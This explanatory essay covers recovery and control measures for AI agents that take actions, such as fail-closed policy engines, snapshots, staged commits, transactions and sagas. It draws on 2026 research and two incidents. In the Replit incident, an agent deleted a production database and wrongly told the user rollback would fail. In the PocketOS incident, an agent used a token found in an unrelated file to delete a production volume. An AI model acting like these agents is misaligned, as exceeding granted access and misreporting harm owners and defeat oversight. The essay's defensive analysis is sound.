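After an interruption, the next step could be to retry, wait, reverse a step, continue with unrelated work or call a person. Zhu and colleagues tested whether language models choose well among these options. They made 58 pairings of a model with an interrupted task and ran each pairing twice, with software blocking unsafe steps both times. The models reached a safe and provably complete result in 9 of the 58 pairings when they had only the evidence about what had happened, and in 30 when a planning program also recommended the next step.

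The planner may have been more elaborate than necessary. In a separate test without language models, it completed 28 of 37 tasks, and so did three simpler methods. Zhu and colleagues didn't try giving the models advice from a simpler method. The planner also had a list of every way each service might behave, which the owner of the invoice agent wouldn't have.

### When the policy engine is unavailable

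When a policy engine crashes or loses its connection, a system that fails closed refuses every action until the engine returns, while one that fails open lets actions through.

If the invoice agent's engine is down for two hours and the system fails closed, a few payments go out late. If it fails open, neither cap applies, and everything in the account could be lost. An attacker could then remove the limits by crashing the engine. Payments should therefore fail closed, while the agent can continue to read orders and write drafts.

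Failing closed hurts people waiting for the agent's work, such as suppliers and staff, who notice at once and complain. When an agent fails open, the person harmed by an unchecked action may never find out, as when an employee's salary is leaked. An operator who responds only to complaints will therefore gradually come to favour failing open. For some agents, though, failing closed is more dangerous. If an agent that orders medicine for a pharmacy is blocked, patients could go without. The pharmacy could keep a copy of the simplest rules on the agent's own machine and allow small, routine orders during an outage.

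Some systems fail open by design even while everything is running. The gate in *Think Before You Act*, for example, lets a third attempt through. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes a gate that fails closed in a similar situation. If the gate would permit an edit only because the harness saves a backup first, and the backup fails, the gate treats the edit as irreversible.

### Snapshots

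The simplest way to reverse an action is to copy the data beforehand and put the copy back. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly:

- The copy is complete.
- Whoever restores it already has the authority to do so, without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen the changed version or acted on it.

A copy of the firm's ledger can meet all three. A copy of a mailbox can't recall an email that a supplier has read.

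Restoring a snapshot can also destroy other people's work. If the owner restores the ledger to how it stood at nine o'clock, she loses the entry a colleague made at ten. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files that someone else edited after the agent did. Restoring the saved file erased the later edit in all eight cases. A program that merged the versions removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

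A snapshot also covers only what its designers included. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says that the company's coding agent takes snapshots of a project, including its files, its database and the conversation with the agent. Rolling back restores the database only if the user selects it, and restoring the production database, which customers use, requires a separate procedure. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted data from a user's production database. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told the user a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself. Replit then automatically separated development databases from production ones so that an agent working on one wouldn't alter the other.

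### Staging changes until commit

Instead of undoing a change, a system can delay it. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, present a harness component that treats a whole task as one unit. With Cordon, the Northgate payment would go like this:

1. The agent marks the invoice as paid. The change goes into a private copy of the ledger, which the agent can read but nobody else sees.
2. The agent requests the payment and writes an email to Northgate. Both wait in an outbox.
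3. When the agent has finished, Cordon checks all the changes together, including which data influenced which message.
4. If they pass, Cordon commits, which means that it copies the ledger changes into the real ledger and releases the contents of the outbox. If they fail, it discards everything.

A refused payment then can't leave a false "paid" entry in the ledger. But the bank can still reject the payment after the commit, because Cordon updates local files and releases outside actions in separate steps. The ledger should therefore list the payment as "pending" until the bank confirms it.

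Chen and colleagues wrote 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden effect, and Cordon stopped all 45 before the effect took place. Nine existing kinds of partial defence stopped 14 in total, but each was tested on only five workflows, so the comparison overstates Cordon's advantage. Agents did about as well on ordinary tasks with Cordon as without it.

The results on undoing are more informative. After a deliberately failed step, Cordon discarded the changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could resume in all 15 trials. Developers often use Git, a program that records versions of files, to undo changes. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences behind because it ignores files it isn't already tracking, and the task could not resume in any trial. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 of 15 trials and failed where the agent had changed a file's permissions. In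 the 45 workflows, when a simulated reviewer approved every request, Cordon lengthened the average task from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval.

### Transactions across several tools

Databases group changes into transactions, so that either all of them take effect or none do. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends this idea to an agent's whole task. The task commits only if its result meets the required conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for what the agent did. The firm can update its ledger and its invoice list in one such transaction if both are in the same database, but the transaction doesn't cover the bank or the mail server.

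*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles this by treating tools differently according to their effects. It carries out reversible actions at once and undoes them if the task fails. It delays changes to local files until the commit. For an irreversible action, such as sending an email, it tells the agent that the message is queued and sends it only at the commit. It also waits until earlier tasks that use the same resources have finished.

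In one experiment, agents did shop-assistant tasks while 30% of their tool calls failed. With Atomix they completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving any mess. Restarting from a saved checkpoint did about as well, with 16, while the other methods managed two at most. Email separated the two leaders. Mohammadi and colleagues cancelled 500 tasks whose emails should then never have gone out:

| Method | Emails sent anyway |
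|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Restart from a checkpoint | 200 of 500 |
| Carry out each step and compensate afterwards | 400 of 500 |
| Atomix with email wrongly labelled as reversible or delayable | 300 of 500 |

Two older methods also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row shows how much depends on a developer's labels. Errors in describing which resources a tool touches matter too. If the description is too broad, the system fails closed, making agents wait for each other needlessly. A description that is too narrow lets conflicting changes through, so the system fails open.

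No system of this kind can guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both happen or both not happen. If Atomix releases a payment and the mail server then rejects the accompanying email, the payment stands. Atomix records which actions went through and which didn't, so a person can deal with the rest.

### Compensation and sagas

Many actions take effect immediately and have no snapshot, but a later action can make up for them. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas, which split a long transaction into steps T₁, T₂, … and give each step a compensating step C₁, C₂, … If step k fails, the system runs

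Cₖ₋₁, Cₖ₋₂, …, C₁

in reverse order, so that it undoes later steps before the ones they relied on. For the invoice agent, the compensation for reserving money is to release it, and the compensation for a payment is to ask for a refund.

Running a saga backwards isn't always sensible. If the payment to Northgate succeeds and only the ledger entry fails, the owner wants the entry made rather than the payment reversed. It also helps to end the saga with any steps that nobody can compensate. For example, the agent should email Northgate about a payment only after the bank has confirmed it.

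Agents don't reliably fix their own mistakes. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, and even the most capable models didn't fully recover with the basic strategies the paper tried. *UndoBench* (2026) found that agents often repeated an action when the confirmation of the first attempt was lost.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary software to manage recovery when an agent's tool call fails. RAC logs every call. After a failure, it retries the call, then has a language model look for another tool that could do the same thing. If neither works, it undoes the earlier actions in reverse order by running a compensating action for each, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". The tools' developers specify these pairs where possible; otherwise, a language model does. On complex tasks, RAC was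 at least 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery planned by a language model, both in time and in the amount of text the models processed.

RAC's design has a serious gap because when it finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. An email to a supplier has no true compensation, so RAC would treat it like a harmless lookup. In the published procedure, the rollback also stops at the first compensation that fails, which leaves the task partly undone.

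Compensation gets harder when agents share data, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out. Suppose one agent records a credit of 300 for damaged boxes, and another deducts it from Northgate's next payment. Cancelling the credit then makes that payment 300 too small, so undoing the first agent's work also means correcting the payment.

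### How strict the check before each action should be

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each. The examples here apply their scheme to the invoice agent.

| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading an order | Act alone |
| Restorable | Editing a draft email | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | Paying a supplier who will refund a mistake | Ask, or act within an approved budget |
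| Hard to recover | Deleting emails that only the mail provider can restore | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Sending an email that a supplier reads | Never act alone |

The last row is too strict for this agent, which would need the owner's approval to ask a supplier for an order number. Waghmare and Sufi themselves say that reversibility doesn't replace a judgement of severity. A short calculation can combine the two. Let L be the loss if a mistaken action stands, r the chance that reversing it works, and C the cost of reversing it. The expected harm from a mistake is then

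H = (1 − r)L + rC

If a share p of such actions are mistaken, and a check that costs k per action catches a share d of the mistakes, the check is worth having when

p × d × H > k

Suppose that one action in 100 is mistaken, that the owner catches half of the mistakes she reviews, and that each review costs 2 in time:

| Action | L | r | C | H | Value of a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a draft | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.005 |
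| Ask a supplier for an order number | 5 | 0 | – | 5 | 0.025 |
| Pay 4,800 to a registered supplier | 4,800 | 0.95 | 20 | 259 | 1.30 |
| Pay 4,800 to a new account | 4,800 | 0.1 | 20 | 4,322 | 21.61 |
| Email bank records to an outsider | 10,000 | 0 | – | 10,000 | 50 |

The figures are invented, but the rows would stay in the same order even if the figures changed a lot. The owner should review payments to new accounts and emails that contain bank data, and leave the rest to software. Reviewing payments to new accounts would be worthwhile even if she caught only 14% of mistakes, about the rate in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. A fixed rule such as the cap of 5,000 takes almost no effort to apply, so it should be checked before every payment. The two payments use the same tool, and one is hard to recover only because of its recipient, so an action's class has to depend on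 the call's arguments as well as its tool.

Classes alone don't reduce approval requests much. In 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, Waghmare and Sufi's scheme would have required 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule requiring approval before every change. Only 119 of the 770 runs in which the agent had succeeded would have gone through without a request. People can also disagree about the classes. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with an AI system's help, his rating matched the draft list for 75 and was stricter for 67.

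Making an action easier to cancel often takes less effort than checking it more thoroughly. If the harness holds outgoing emails for 15 minutes, the owner can cancel a bad one before anybody reads it. She can also stop a bad payment if the harness collects the day's payments in one list for her approval.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the production database, and the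 deletion took about nine seconds.

According to the founder's own account (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*), the agent had found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. He had created the token to manage web domains and didn't realise that it could also delete volumes. The agent's instructions forbade destructive Git commands unless someone asked for them. Crane reads this rule as covering the deletion of a volume, which isn't a Git command, but no instruction could have blocked the request anyway.

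Railway's website gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, the interface through which programs send commands, deleted volumes immediately. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion also made the backups look unavailable. Crane fell back on a three-month-old copy, and rental offices couldn't find bookings for customers at the counter. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and it restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive stepping in, more than a day after the disruption began.

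Several measures would have prevented the loss or shortened it:

| Measure | Type | Effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
| A sandbox without the file that held the token | Access limit | The agent can't send the request |
| A token that can change only domains | Access limit | Railway refuses the request |
| Confirmation by a person before Railway deletes a production volume | Action policy | The request waits |
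| A 48-hour delay before deletion | Recovery | Crane undoes it himself |
| A recent backup that Crane controls, stored elsewhere | Recovery | He loses only the changes since the last copy |

Abdelwahab writes that a token with the right scope existed but that the website didn't make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he describes cover a single workspace, project or environment. A token meant for managing the production environment's domains might therefore still have been able to delete that environment's volumes, so Crane's complaint that he couldn't limit a token by operation seems fair.

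It also matters where the confirmation step happens. The agent sent its request straight to Railway's API with an ordinary command, so a gateway in front of Railway's own agent tools would not have intercepted it. A check inside the API applies however the request is sent.

Railway chose the delay, and its *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced that deletions through the API would also be reversible for 48 hours. This would have reduced more than a day of disruption to minutes. Nobody has to predict what an agent might do, but somebody has to notice the deletion within two days. A missing production database is obvious, but an agent could delete a volume of old invoices that nobody might look for until the next audit.
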